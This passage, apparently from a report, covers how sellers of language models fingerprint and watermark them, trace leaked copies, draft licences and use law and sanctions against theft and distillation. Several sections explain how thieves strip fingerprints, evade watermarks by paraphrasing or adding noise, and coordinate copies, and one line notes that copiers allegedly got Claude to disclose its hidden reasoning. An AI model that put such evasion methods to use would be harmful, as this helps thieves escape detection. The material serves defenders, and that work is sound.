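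Marking a model lowers its quality somewhat, even for honest customers. The marked copies kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on average, but one model's score on a reading test fell from 45.7% to 38.3%, and another's score on a coding test fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. A seller should run such tests on its marked copies, because the customer will receive one of those, not the original.

A simpler fingerprint is a set of secret prompts with unusual answers. The seller fine-tunes the model to give those answers, then checks a suspected copy by sending the prompts to its API as an ordinary customer would. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, chose answers that are uncommon but still sensible. They ranked the possible next tokens by probability, skipped those that made up the first 80%, and picked one of the next three at random. They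 could add 24,576 of these prompt-answer pairs to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B without a significant loss of performance, whereas pairing ordinary questions with completely random answers caused a marked loss after 256 pairs. When they inserted 8,192 of their pairs and then fine-tuned the model on other data, over 60% of the fingerprints survived.

In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) teach the model private knowledge instead of fixed answers. They wrote more than 300 short texts about the jobs, habits and relationships of six invented people from two families, then trained the model further on them. To test a suspect model through its API, the seller sends the first half of each text and measures how many words the model's continuation shares with the real second half. The seller does the same with texts never used for training and compares the two sets of scores.

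A seller can also leave the model unchanged and, as ProFLingo does, search for strange strings of characters that make it, but not other models, give a chosen answer. This doesn't reduce the model's quality and works even if the seller forgot to mark the model, but every copy responds in the same way, so it can't show which customer leaked the model. The strings are also fragile. When Xu and colleagues deleted 5% of the characters, ProFLingo's success rate on Llama 2 fell from 100% to 26%.

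Xu and colleagues fine-tuned marked models on three public datasets and measured how much of each fingerprint remained. The table gives the lowest and highest results. Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash both use secret prompts and answers.

| Fingerprint | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 0% | 12.5% to 87.5% | 0% |
| Chain & Hash | 0% | 0% to 10% | 0% |
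| ProFLingo | 74% to 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| KinGuard | 62% to 98% | 92% to 100% | 73% to 81% |

KinGuard's figure is the probability that a randomly chosen secret text scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so it isn't comparable with the other figures, which give the share of secret prompts that still work. Chance would give 50%, and a model without the fingerprint scored 55%, so a result of 62% is too weak to accuse anyone, while 98% is strong evidence. When Xu and colleagues merged the marked Llama 2 with a model specialised in mathematics, KinGuard's score stayed near 100%, but the merging quickly erased the fingerprints from the two methods that use fixed answers.

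### How often luck looks like guilt

Suppose that a seller sends ten secret prompts to a suspect's API, and that an innocent model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of matching each answer. The probability of exactly three matches is

C(10, 3) × 0.001³ × 0.999⁷ = 0.000000119,

where C(10, 3) = 120 is the number of ways to choose three prompts out of ten. Four or more matches add almost nothing to this, so three or more happen by luck about once in 8 million tries.

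This depends on the 1-in-1,000 figure, which the seller has to measure. The answers that Nasery, Hayase and colleagues chose had an average probability of 1.4% in the unmarked model. Because they picked each answer at random from three tokens, they could guarantee only that any other model would match at most a third of the time on average.

| Chance of matching each prompt | 3 or more of 10 by luck | 5 or more of 10 by luck |
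| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 4 trillion |
| 1.4% | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 8 million |
| 1 in 3 | 70% | 21% |

The seller can make up for a high chance of accidental matches by using more prompts. If an innocent model matches each answer with probability at most 1/k, the probability of m or more matches among M prompts is at most exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²). With k = 3, the probability that an innocent model matches at least 60 of 100 prompts is at most 1 in 1.5 million.

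Testing many suspects also raises the risk of a false accusation. If an innocent model has a 1.4% chance of matching on each prompt, a seller that tests 1,000 innocent models and accuses any with three matches has a 26% chance of accusing at least one. If each of 50 customers has its own ten prompts, the seller makes 50 comparisons per suspect, or 50,000 in all. Even if the chance of a match is only 1 in 1,000 per prompt, the seller then has a 0.6% chance of making at least one false accusation.

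All these calculations assume that the matches are independent. They may not be if the suspect's model and the seller's were both built from the same public model, because both might tend to give the same uncommon answer. Before accusing anyone, the seller should run its prompts on its own unmarked model and on other companies' models derived from the same source. If those models match often, the prompts are poor evidence, whatever the formula gives.

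Every test also uses up prompts, because the suspect can record them and block them later. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues advise assuming that a prompt becomes public after one use. At ten prompts a test, a set of 1,024 lasts for about 100 tests. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González use fewer prompts by sending them one at a time and stopping as soon as there is strong enough evidence against a customer or in the suspect's favour. They allowed a one-in-a-million chance of a false accusation.

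### Deliberate removal and false claims

Fine-tuning damages fingerprints by accident. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tests deliberate attempts to defeat them. It considers a company that runs a stolen model behind its own API and knows the fingerprinting method but not the secret prompts. The company can refuse prompts that look like gibberish and alter answers that the model gives with abnormal confidence.

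They tested ten methods on models with about one billion and eight billion weights. For nine of the methods, between 94% and 100% of the secret prompts no longer gave the expected result, and the models remained useful to ordinary customers. For the tenth, which teaches the model to put a statistical pattern in its answers on subjects such as health, 65% of the prompts stopped working. KinGuard came later and wasn't among the ten, but Xu and colleagues tested it against one technique for finding hidden answers. The technique exposed none of KinGuard's secret texts but all of those in Instructional Fingerprinting.

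Making the model less confident about its secret answers would hide them better, but the model would also be more likely to forget them during fine-tuning. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of these methods, suggests that hidden answers may be inherently vulnerable to anyone who probes for them.

Partial removal may still leave enough evidence to trace the leak. If a company blocks 94% of the secret answers, six out of 100 prompts still work. If an innocent model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of matching each answer, it would match six or more in about one of every 900 million 100-prompt tests. The seller can rely on this only if it has a few hundred prompts to spare and has carefully measured the chance of a match.

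The experiments also assumed that the seller could reach the model only through the thief's API. In the Mistral leak, anyone could download the files, so Mistral could have run the model itself without any filter. Secret prompts are therefore most useful when the leaker publishes the weights. They are least useful against a company that quietly runs the weights inside its own product, where the seller would need a court order to inspect them.

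A dishonest seller could also falsely claim a rival's model by recording some of its unusual answers and saying it had planted them. Chain & Hash addresses this by using a hash function to decide which answer belongs to which prompt, so the owner can't simply choose pairs to suit the model it is claiming. But in the other two tests, fine-tuning erased nearly all of its marks and deliberate removal defeated all of them. A seller using another method can get similar protection by lodging a hash of its secret prompts and answers with a neutral party before the first delivery.

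Fingerprint-style tests have settled at least one public dispute. In 2024, the developers of Llama3-V released it without crediting MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, the model they had derived it from. Outsiders tested Llama3-V with ordinary prompts, and its developers eventually withdrew it.

### Customers who compare their copies

If each customer's copy has a different mark, customers can work together to find and remove the marks. Suppose that one weight is 0.52 in customer A's copy and 0.48 in customer B's, and the copies are otherwise identical. The two customers can compare their files, find the difference and leak a version with 0.50, which matches neither. *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (Boneh and Shaw) described this problem for software, documents, music and video. If the marks are responses to secret prompts, the colluders can run both models and refuse to answer whenever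 the outputs disagree. One dishonest company can also do this alone by buying two copies under different names, so the identity checks that protect an API matter here too. A seller that puts a new mark on a replacement for a lost file also gives the same customer two versions to compare.

Customers who collude can't detect a mark that their copies share by comparing them. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) explains the idea with film reviewers, each of whom receives a slightly different cut. Colluding reviewers can splice scenes from their copies into a pirated version, but every scene still comes from one of those copies. With a collusion-resistant code, the distributor can choose the differences so that at least one of the culprits can be identified, as long as there are no more of them than the code allows for.

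*Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) assigns the marks at random, and later researchers extended the method to more than two symbols. For each position in the code, the seller draws a secret probability p for each symbol, then uses those probabilities to draw each customer's symbol. When a leaked copy contains a symbol at some position, each customer with the same symbol there gains √((1 − p)/p) points, and everyone else loses √(p/(1 − p)). For example, a symbol with p = 0.1 gives 3 points to the customers who have it and takes a third of a point from the rest, so an innocent customer's expected score is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. A culprit's score tends to rise with each position, because the leaked symbols came from the culprits' copies.

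The code has to be long. According to Skoric, Katzenbeisser and Celik (2007), in *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes*, a code with two symbols needs about π²c² ln(n/η) positions, where c is the number of colluders, n the number of customers and η the probability of a false accusation. For 50 customers and a one-in-a-million risk of false accusation, the code needs about 700 positions for two colluders, 4,400 for five and 17,500 for ten. Raising the number of customers to 5,000 adds only about a quarter to the length, but doubling the number of colluders quadruples it. In Boneh and Shaw's older codes, whose length is roughly the square of Tardos's, doubling the number of colluders multiplies the length by 16.

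Researchers have tested such codes on language models, though not on the largest ones. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues included each secret prompt in each copy with a probability of 24%. With 2,048 copies and groups of three colluders, they almost always identified a culprit once each copy had about 500 prompts. The number of prompts needed for their guarantee against the cleverest possible colluders grows with 2ᴷKᴷ⁺¹, where K is the number of colluders, and soon becomes impractical. They argue that large groups are unlikely because running K models costs K times as much, but this doesn't apply to colluders who average their weights into a single model.

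Liu and colleagues tested averaging on five models with up to about 30 billion weights. The table gives the largest group of colluders from which they identified at least one member in every trial.

| Code | 100 customers | 1,000 customers | 10,000 customers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 positions, 4 symbols | 100 | 20 | 8 |
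| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 100 | 64 | 20 |

These results are much better than the formula predicts. A code of 16 positions with four symbols carries as much information as 32 positions with two, yet it caught groups of 30, while the formula requires 700 positions to catch a group of two. The code did so well because plain averaging leaves a trace of every colluder's mark. If a quarter of the colluders had a certain symbol, its adjustment remains in the weights at a quarter of its strength, and the seller can measure that. Tardos's codes are meant to work however the colluders combine their copies, and real colluders might choose a method that makes tracing harder than averaging does. The seller also had the averaged weights in these tests, so the tests don't show that it could trace colluders through an API.

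Recent work on other kinds of model tries to prevent collusion as well as trace it. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes marking image generators so that a model combined from several copies no longer works. *BlackCATT* (2026), which deals with federated learning, where several participants train one model together, found that adding different secret answers to each copy wasn't enough to trace colluders, and that training the marks against simulated collusion helped. It also warns that a participant could leak an earlier version with a weaker mark. A seller faces the same risk if it starts marking its model only after the first few deliveries, and a single unmarked copy also lets other customers find the marks in theirs.

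### Marks that pass into a distilled copy

A fingerprint in the weights doesn't help if a rival distils the model through its API, because the rival's model has its own weights. The seller can instead add an output watermark, a statistical pattern in the text the model generates. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly favours the green ones. The division changes after each token. If half the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, and only about one such text in 75,000 would contain 130 or more by chance.

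A model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the watermark's pattern, an effect called radioactivity. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites tests, run without access to the teacher's weights, in which the pattern in a student model's output would arise by chance less than once in 10³⁰ tries. *TextSeal* (2026) reports even stronger evidence. Its student models, built from a Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights, improved by 10 to 15 points on school mathematics whether or not the training text was watermarked. The watermark may therefore let the seller prove that someone copied the model, though it doesn't prevent the copying.

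Some of these figures rely on access that a seller wouldn't have. *Watermark Basins* (2026) points out that one standard test needs the suspect model's weights and the exact text the rival trained on, and proposes one that works through an API instead.

A rival can also paraphrase the model's answers before training on them. According to *Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026), this can remove a watermark based on the choice of tokens while keeping the knowledge. The paper suggests marking the way the model interacts with users, because paraphrasing is less likely to erase that.

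*δ-Steal* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise during training to the numbers that represent the text inside the rival's model, without changing the text itself. The noise makes the watermark harder to detect. In the best case, with a student built on the open model Mistral 7B, 96.95% of answers escaped detection. Even with the least noise in the main tests, when 89% of its answers escaped, the Mistral student's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 58.6% to 42.3%. Llama 2 lost only 1.5 points at a higher noise level, but just 68% of its answers escaped.

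The method also worked less well as the rival collected more data. With Llama 2, the share of answers that escaped detection fell from 98% with 100 training examples to 45% with 100,000. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported were larger still, so the student models they produced might be easier to detect.

The escape rate also understates what the seller can find out, because it applies to a single answer and a seller can collect thousands. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary answers, it should flag about 20 of 2,000 answers from an innocent model. At an escape rate of 96.95%, it would flag about 61 of 2,000 answers from the copier's model, and an innocent model would almost never get that many flags by chance. The seller would have to measure the 1% false-flag rate on models like the suspect's, for the same reason as with secret prompts.

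When a rival uses the model only to score another model's answers, as DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude, there is no text to watermark. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) hides a mark in the scores, so that a model trained on them adopts recognisable forms of answer and ways of solving problems. The mark was still detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* announced that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* adds that the mark will be in any text longer than 200 tokens and won't identify the user or organisation. Anthropic therefore couldn't use it to tell which account supplied a copier with text.

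Widespread watermarking may also make innocent companies look guilty. Customers publish Claude's answers on websites, where other companies collect training data. *Watermark Basins* cites research on images in which a model's watermark was detectable even when only 1% of its training data carried it. If the same is true of text, a company that never queried Claude could train a model that carries Claude's watermark. A seller that finds its watermark in a rival's model can reasonably conclude that the rival trained on the seller's text, but needs other evidence, such as account records, to show that the rival took the text from the seller's API.

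## Contracts, law and the response to a leak

A fingerprint may show which customer's copy leaked, but the seller also needs legal grounds to act. These may come from trade-secret law, copyright, contract or the laws against computer intrusion. Most of these rules predate the sale of language models, and they fit stolen files much better than copied model behaviour.

### What each body of law covers

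In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of secret business information sue anyone who takes it by improper means. The information has to be valuable because rivals don't have it, and the owner has to take reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's trade secrets directive, also from 2016, sets nearly the same test. Unpublished weights fit this test well. The measures needn't be perfect, so a seller that encrypts the weights and logs every key release has a good case even if someone steals them, while a developer that leaves its model unprotected in a phone app's package has a poor one.

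Both laws generally allow people to study a product they lawfully hold. The US act doesn't count reverse engineering as improper means, and the EU directive permits taking an object apart unless the holder has a valid duty not to. A hospital that tapped its own server's memory to get the weights could argue that it was only studying its own machine. The seller can counter this argument with a contract that requires the hospital to keep the weights secret and bans it from extracting them.

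Trade-secret law can also apply to people who signed no contract, such as a rival that buys the file from a hospital employee and knows, or should know, that it is stolen. But it protects information only while it is secret. In 2004 a California appeals court overturned an injunction against a man who had posted code for decrypting DVDs, because so many people had copied the code by then that it was probably no longer secret.

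Copyright would be more useful after a leak because it survives publication, but whether it covers weights is unsettled. Copyright protects what human authors create, and a program sets the value of each weight. A seller can reply that its engineers chose the data and the training method. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, think that weights and outputs are mostly not copyrightable. The seller has a stronger copyright claim to its inference software, because people wrote at least part of it.

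Contracts can forbid almost anything but generally bind only the parties. Mistral could have sued the customer whose employee leaked its model, but it had no contract with the thousands of other people who might download the file. Enforcing terms of service is uncertain even against a party. Henderson and Lemley point out that model makers had suspended accounts for breaches but hadn't gone to court for damages or an injunction. They also warn that US copyright law may override a contract claim that only recreates copyright in material that copyright law leaves free to use.

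The main US law against computer intrusion is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that since the Supreme Court's 2021 *Van Buren* decision, breaking a website's terms generally isn't enough to violate the act. Getting past a barrier can violate it. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records.

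A seller has a reason to close a suspected copier's account openly, because a copier that returns under a false name has evaded a barrier, and the seller's log of the ban and the return is evidence of that. An open ban also warns the copier, which is the argument for secretly spoiling the answers it receives instead.

### Whether distillation is theft

Sokhansanj argues that distillation by itself is not theft under any of these laws. The copier never touches the seller's code, so it can't infringe the code's copyright, and copyright doesn't protect AI-written answers because they have no human author. Trade-secret law protects only what the owner keeps secret, and anyone with an account can get the answers.

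The best counterargument is about scale. In *Compulife v. Newman*, an appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass scraping of insurance quotes that anyone could request individually, because the scrapers had allegedly taken enough of the underlying database to threaten the company that owned it. Sokhansanj thinks the decision doesn't extend to distillation, since the case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code.

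Sokhansanj accepts that his conclusion about trade secrets would change if copiers obtained a model's full private reasoning, but he wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence they had. In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had done roughly this by getting Claude to turn its hidden reasoning back into text. If Anthropic can prove it, the trade-secret claim is stronger than Sokhansanj suggests. Withholding the reasoning therefore has some legal value, even though a copier can rebuild a usable version from a summary.

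### What courts have done so far

The closest decision on copied weights comes from China. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, had trained a model that transforms people's photographs, and Yiruike used it in its own app, B612. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin on appeal. The court protected the model under the general clause of China's unfair-competition law, not under copyright (National Law Review, *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, 2025). According to IP Helpdesk (2025), an EU advisory service, the court treated the model's structure and parameters as a competitive advantage that Douyin had gained through extensive training, and found that using them directly for a substitute product violated business ethics.

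Under that reasoning, Douyin didn't need to be the "author" of its weights or to rely on a contract with Yiruike. But the reasoning applies to a company that used the file itself, so a rival that trained its own weights on Douyin's pictures would have a better defence.

American cases have mostly involved employees. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for taking thousands of pages about Google's AI technology. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) lists seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The material included chip designs, so the verdict shows that trade-secret law can protect the know-how around a model.

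In August 2025 the AI company xAI sued a former employee, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had uploaded its whole source code to a personal cloud account. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) combined four claims: breach of his confidentiality agreement, trade-secret misappropriation, violation of California's computer-access law, and fraud. These are only one side's allegations, but the list is a useful model for a seller, because the contract claim can succeed even if a court decides that the material wasn't secret enough to be a trade secret.

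Winning a case against a leaker doesn't prove that a rival used the leaked material. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, uses the xAI dispute to illustrate this problem. It may be impossible to show that stolen source code contributed to a particular ability of a finished model without deep access to the defendant's systems and records. The use of stolen weights should be easier to prove, because an expert can compare the two files number by number once a court orders the rival to hand over its file.

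There is little case law on distillation itself. Sokhansanj mentions one suit that claimed trade-secret theft through jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). Observers found the claim highly questionable, and the case settled before a court considered its merits. A seller that sues over distillation today would be paying to litigate questions that courts have not yet settled.

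### Clauses for a licence

Because the general law leaves gaps, the contract has to do much of the work. Each of these clauses answers a particular risk.

| Clause | Risk it meets | Where it falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted sites and users | Copies on laptops, in backups and with contractors | The seller may learn of a breach only from an audit or a leak |
| No training on outputs | Distillation by the customer | Hard to prove, and doesn't bind someone who buys the logs |
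| No reverse engineering or extraction | The right to study a lawfully held product | EU law overrides some bans on decompiling software |
| Audit | Unreported copies, broken seals | Hospitals and ministries will resist outside inspectors |
| Key expiry | Use after the licence ends | No effect on unencrypted weights |
| Deletion | Copies left over at the end | A signed certificate doesn't prove that no copy remains |
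| Notice of breach | A thief working unnoticed for months | The customer has to notice first |
| Agreed damages | Losses that are hard to prove in court | Courts may refuse to enforce a penalty |
| Escrow | For the buyer, the seller's collapse | One more party holding the weights or the key |

Published licences vary widely in how they restrict the use of a model to train others. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", apart from Llama 2 itself and models derived from it. A year later, the Llama 3.1 licence allowed such training but required any resulting model that was distributed to have a name beginning with "Llama". OpenAI's terms have forbidden customers to use output to develop models that compete with its own.

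When the customer is a business, it is usually better to ban training on the model's answers only for competing products. A bank that has paid for a million answers about its own customers may want to train a small sorting model on them, and the seller loses little if that model stays inside the bank. The licence can allow internal models for named tasks and forbid the customer from selling or publishing them or passing the answers to anyone else. That last ban also gives the seller a claim against a customer that sells its logs, but not against whoever buys them.

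The notice clause should require the customer to report a suspected breach within a day or so, without waiting for confirmation, because the theft may be complete by the time the breach is confirmed.

Agreed damages have to be large to deter theft, because most thieves expect to get away with it. Suppose the weights are worth $20 million to a dishonest customer and the chance of discovery is 10%. Under Stephenson and colleagues' formula for enclave providers, the penalty must be at least $20 million × 0.9/0.1, or $180 million. American courts generally enforce an agreed sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the seller's loss. A seller that stands to lose $200 million in sales could defend the $180 million figure, but few customers could pay it, and a front company would close to avoid paying. The seller can ask for a parent company's guarantee, insurance or a deposit. It can also use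 seals and audits to raise the chance of discovery. At 50%, a penalty of $20 million is enough.

Escrow protects the buyer if the seller goes bankrupt or stops supporting the model. A neutral company holds what the buyer would need to keep running the model and hands it over in either event. A hospital with a sealed copy already has the file, so the escrow company needs to hold only the key and a guest image that will accept it. The contract should define the triggering events narrowly, so that a late software update doesn't release a key worth $200 million. US bankruptcy law also lets a customer keep using licensed trade secrets when a bankrupt seller's trustee cancels the licence, but that right is of little use if nobody can supply the key.

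### Clauses for a trial

A trial agreement needs fewer clauses than a full contract, but it should be in place before the first query. It should limit the number of queries and tokens, forbid any training on the answers, and require the buyer to delete everything except the scores if it decides not to buy. The buyer should also declare which other companies it belongs to and promise to open no other accounts. If it then collects answers through other accounts, it has lied to get access, which gives the seller a stronger claim than a breach of the usage terms alone.

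The seller should also check the buyer's standard confidentiality agreement for a "residuals" clause, which lets the buyer's staff use whatever they remember. The clause does little harm if the buyer sees only the model's answers during the trial, but it could be damaging if the buyer's experts have spent a week studying the weights in the seller's building.

The buyer should in turn require the seller to promise not to train on the test questions, to deliver the file whose hash it sent before the test, and to refund the payment if a replay of the trial fails by more than the agreed margin.

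### H.R. 8283

These contracts don't deter a company in a country where the seller can't enforce a judgment, so American sellers have turned to their government. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April 2026. It would punish a "model extraction attack", meaning unauthorised querying of a closed-source American model "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also get round access controls, use false credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training on outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the queries, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

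The State Department would have 180 days to assess who has carried out such attacks and who supplies the fraudulent accounts. It would publish the attackers' names on a website for up to five years. A committee of agencies would then vote on adding companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. The president could also freeze their property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with them.

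The bill covers only foreign attackers, so it wouldn't help a seller against a rival in California. It requires the vote on the Entity List only for attacks that happen after the first assessment, so the campaigns Anthropic has already reported wouldn't trigger one. The president could still freeze the assets of the companies behind them. The bill protects models whose owners don't willingly share the weights with third parties, so a seller that delivers weights to 50 hospitals might not qualify, though another part of the definition makes an exception for hosting that the owner has authorised.

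The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby News. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) put the cost at $35 million over about five years and expected the bill to affect very few additional people and companies. The bill then stalled, and in mid-November Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

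Supporters of H.R. 8283 had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. In December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* named three measures on chips and chip-making equipment that congressional leaders had agreed to include, and H.R. 8283 wasn't among them. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

### Sanctions without a new law

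The US government already has the power to sanction companies but has mostly held back. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

A month later, after the release of Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in a written statement that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). He did not name a company in the statement.

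In October the State Department sanctioned five entities connected to Ding under a 2022 law on trade-secret theft. The same month, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. According to Steptoe's summary, the reason for that order was data security, not distillation. By late October, the government had imposed sanctions over stolen documents but had only threatened them over distillation. China's Commerce Ministry objected to both the sanctions and the removal order.

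Commentators disagree about whether the 2022 law can also cover distillation. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS recommends considering using it this way. Sokhansanj objects that treating distillation as trade-secret theft for sanctions would eventually change private lawsuits too, creating a new property right in a model's answers without public debate.

### The case for such measures, and the objections

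Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* makes the most careful argument for sanctions. It argues that copiers gain a great deal and risk almost nothing, and that a seller can only close accounts that the copier replaces. The assessment would also produce public evidence, whereas outsiders now rely mostly on the sellers' claims. Because the sanctions would be optional, the president could offer to drop them if a company stopped copying. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, adds that distillation lets Chinese companies get around export controls on chips by copying a model instead of training their own.

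Some supporters of the bill want changes. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects to basing federal sanctions on terms of service, which are private contracts that companies often rewrite. Under the bill as introduced, a German insurer that trained a small model on answers from an American seller's model, in breach of the seller's terms, would have carried out an attack. She would limit the offence to account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each company it names and to explicitly protect academic and security research.

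American companies would bear some of the burden. Cloud providers would have to screen customers for links to listed companies, and firms that built products on Chinese open models might be dealing with a blocked supplier. Just Security accepts these concerns but argues that licences and transition periods can handle them.

Sokhansanj doubts that anyone knows how much harm distillation does. DeepSeek allegedly made the fewest exchanges of the three companies in Anthropic's February report, yet it builds some of China's strongest models. He wants a government institute to measure the effect first. In the meantime, he would act against false accounts and make it easier for sellers to share warnings. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, has a similar aim to the proposal on sharing warnings. It would give developers a defence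 against antitrust claims when they cooperate in good faith on threats such as theft and distillation.

The sellers' own conduct weakens their complaint. They trained on public writing and published research, mostly without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. Musk testified in his case against OpenAI that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another. This conduct is a good argument against giving sellers broad ownership of their models' answers, but a weaker one for tolerating the use of stolen payment cards, which would be fraud whatever the seller had trained on.

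Sokhansanj's narrower approach seems better on present evidence because it targets the conduct that is easiest to prove and leaves ordinary customers alone. Its weakness is that copiers in a country that won't extradite them can keep opening accounts, and only something like sanctions can penalize them there.

### When a copy gets out

The seller first has to confirm that the leaked file is a copy of its model. If the file's hash matches that of a delivered copy, the question is settled. A quantised or fine-tuned copy will have a different hash, so the seller has to compare the weights directly. The rounding in quantisation changes each weight slightly but leaves the overall pattern intact, and two models trained separately from scratch won't share that pattern. Engineers should open the file on an isolated machine, because some model formats can run hidden code when a program loads them.

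The seller should next preserve the evidence, before anyone asks a website to remove anything, since removal may erase the listing. It should save the files, the page, the account name and the upload time, stop its own systems from deleting old key-release and access logs, and ask the host to keep its records. In extraordinary circumstances, a US court can order the seizure of stolen material without first warning the person who has it.

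The seller should revoke keys without waiting for the lawyers. If only access leaked, as with Claude Mythos Preview, cutting it off ends most of the damage. If the weights leaked, revocation protects only copies that are still encrypted. The seller should start with the keys of the suspected customer and of any site with the same flaw, because revoking all 50 customers' keys would leave 49 innocent customers unable to restart their servers. A hospital that relies on the model for urgent work also needs a warning and a substitute.

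To find the source, the seller compares the fingerprint with the key logs, delivery dates and software versions. This identifies which customer's copy leaked, but an employee (as in the Mistral leak), a contractor or an intruder may have taken it without the customer's knowledge. The seller's first letter will usually get more from the customer if it demands records and cooperation than if it makes an accusation. If a stranger posted the file, the seller can sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena the host for the account's details.

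The seller should send notices to hosts as soon as it has preserved the evidence. The quickest route in the United States is a copyright notice, which most large sites act on promptly, but the sender has to state in good faith that the material infringes its copyright. Making that statement about bare weights is a legal risk, so the notice should also mention any of the seller's own code in the package, the stolen trade secret and the host's rules. It should list the file hashes, which let the host find exact duplicates but not altered copies.

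The seller should tell its other customers at once if the same flaw could expose them, and should tell the chip maker if someone broke the security of an enclave. If the model was fine-tuned on private records, a thief may be able to extract some of them, as researchers once extracted faces from a copied face-recognition model. In the EU, a company generally has 72 hours after learning of a personal-data breach to notify the regulator. If the model is good at finding security holes, the seller should also warn the government, because the people at risk are outside its customer base.

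The last decision after a leak is whether to retire the model. Retirement is often a mistake. Withdrawing a chatbot, for example, takes it away from honest customers but doesn't stop the thief from using the stolen copy. Replacing the model makes sense when someone could use the leaked weights to attack the version still in use. An insurer whose fraud detector has leaked needs a new one, trained differently enough that it catches false claims tested against the old one. The seller of a general model will usually do better to release its next model sooner, which reduces the value of the stolen one.

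Much of the damage is permanent. A court can order a named company to delete a file, but it can't reach everyone who downloaded the file, and by then the weights may no longer be a trade secret. Closing the account used to distill a model doesn't remove what the distilled model has already learned. Even if its owner deletes that model, the copies and fine-tuned versions that other people made from it will remain.
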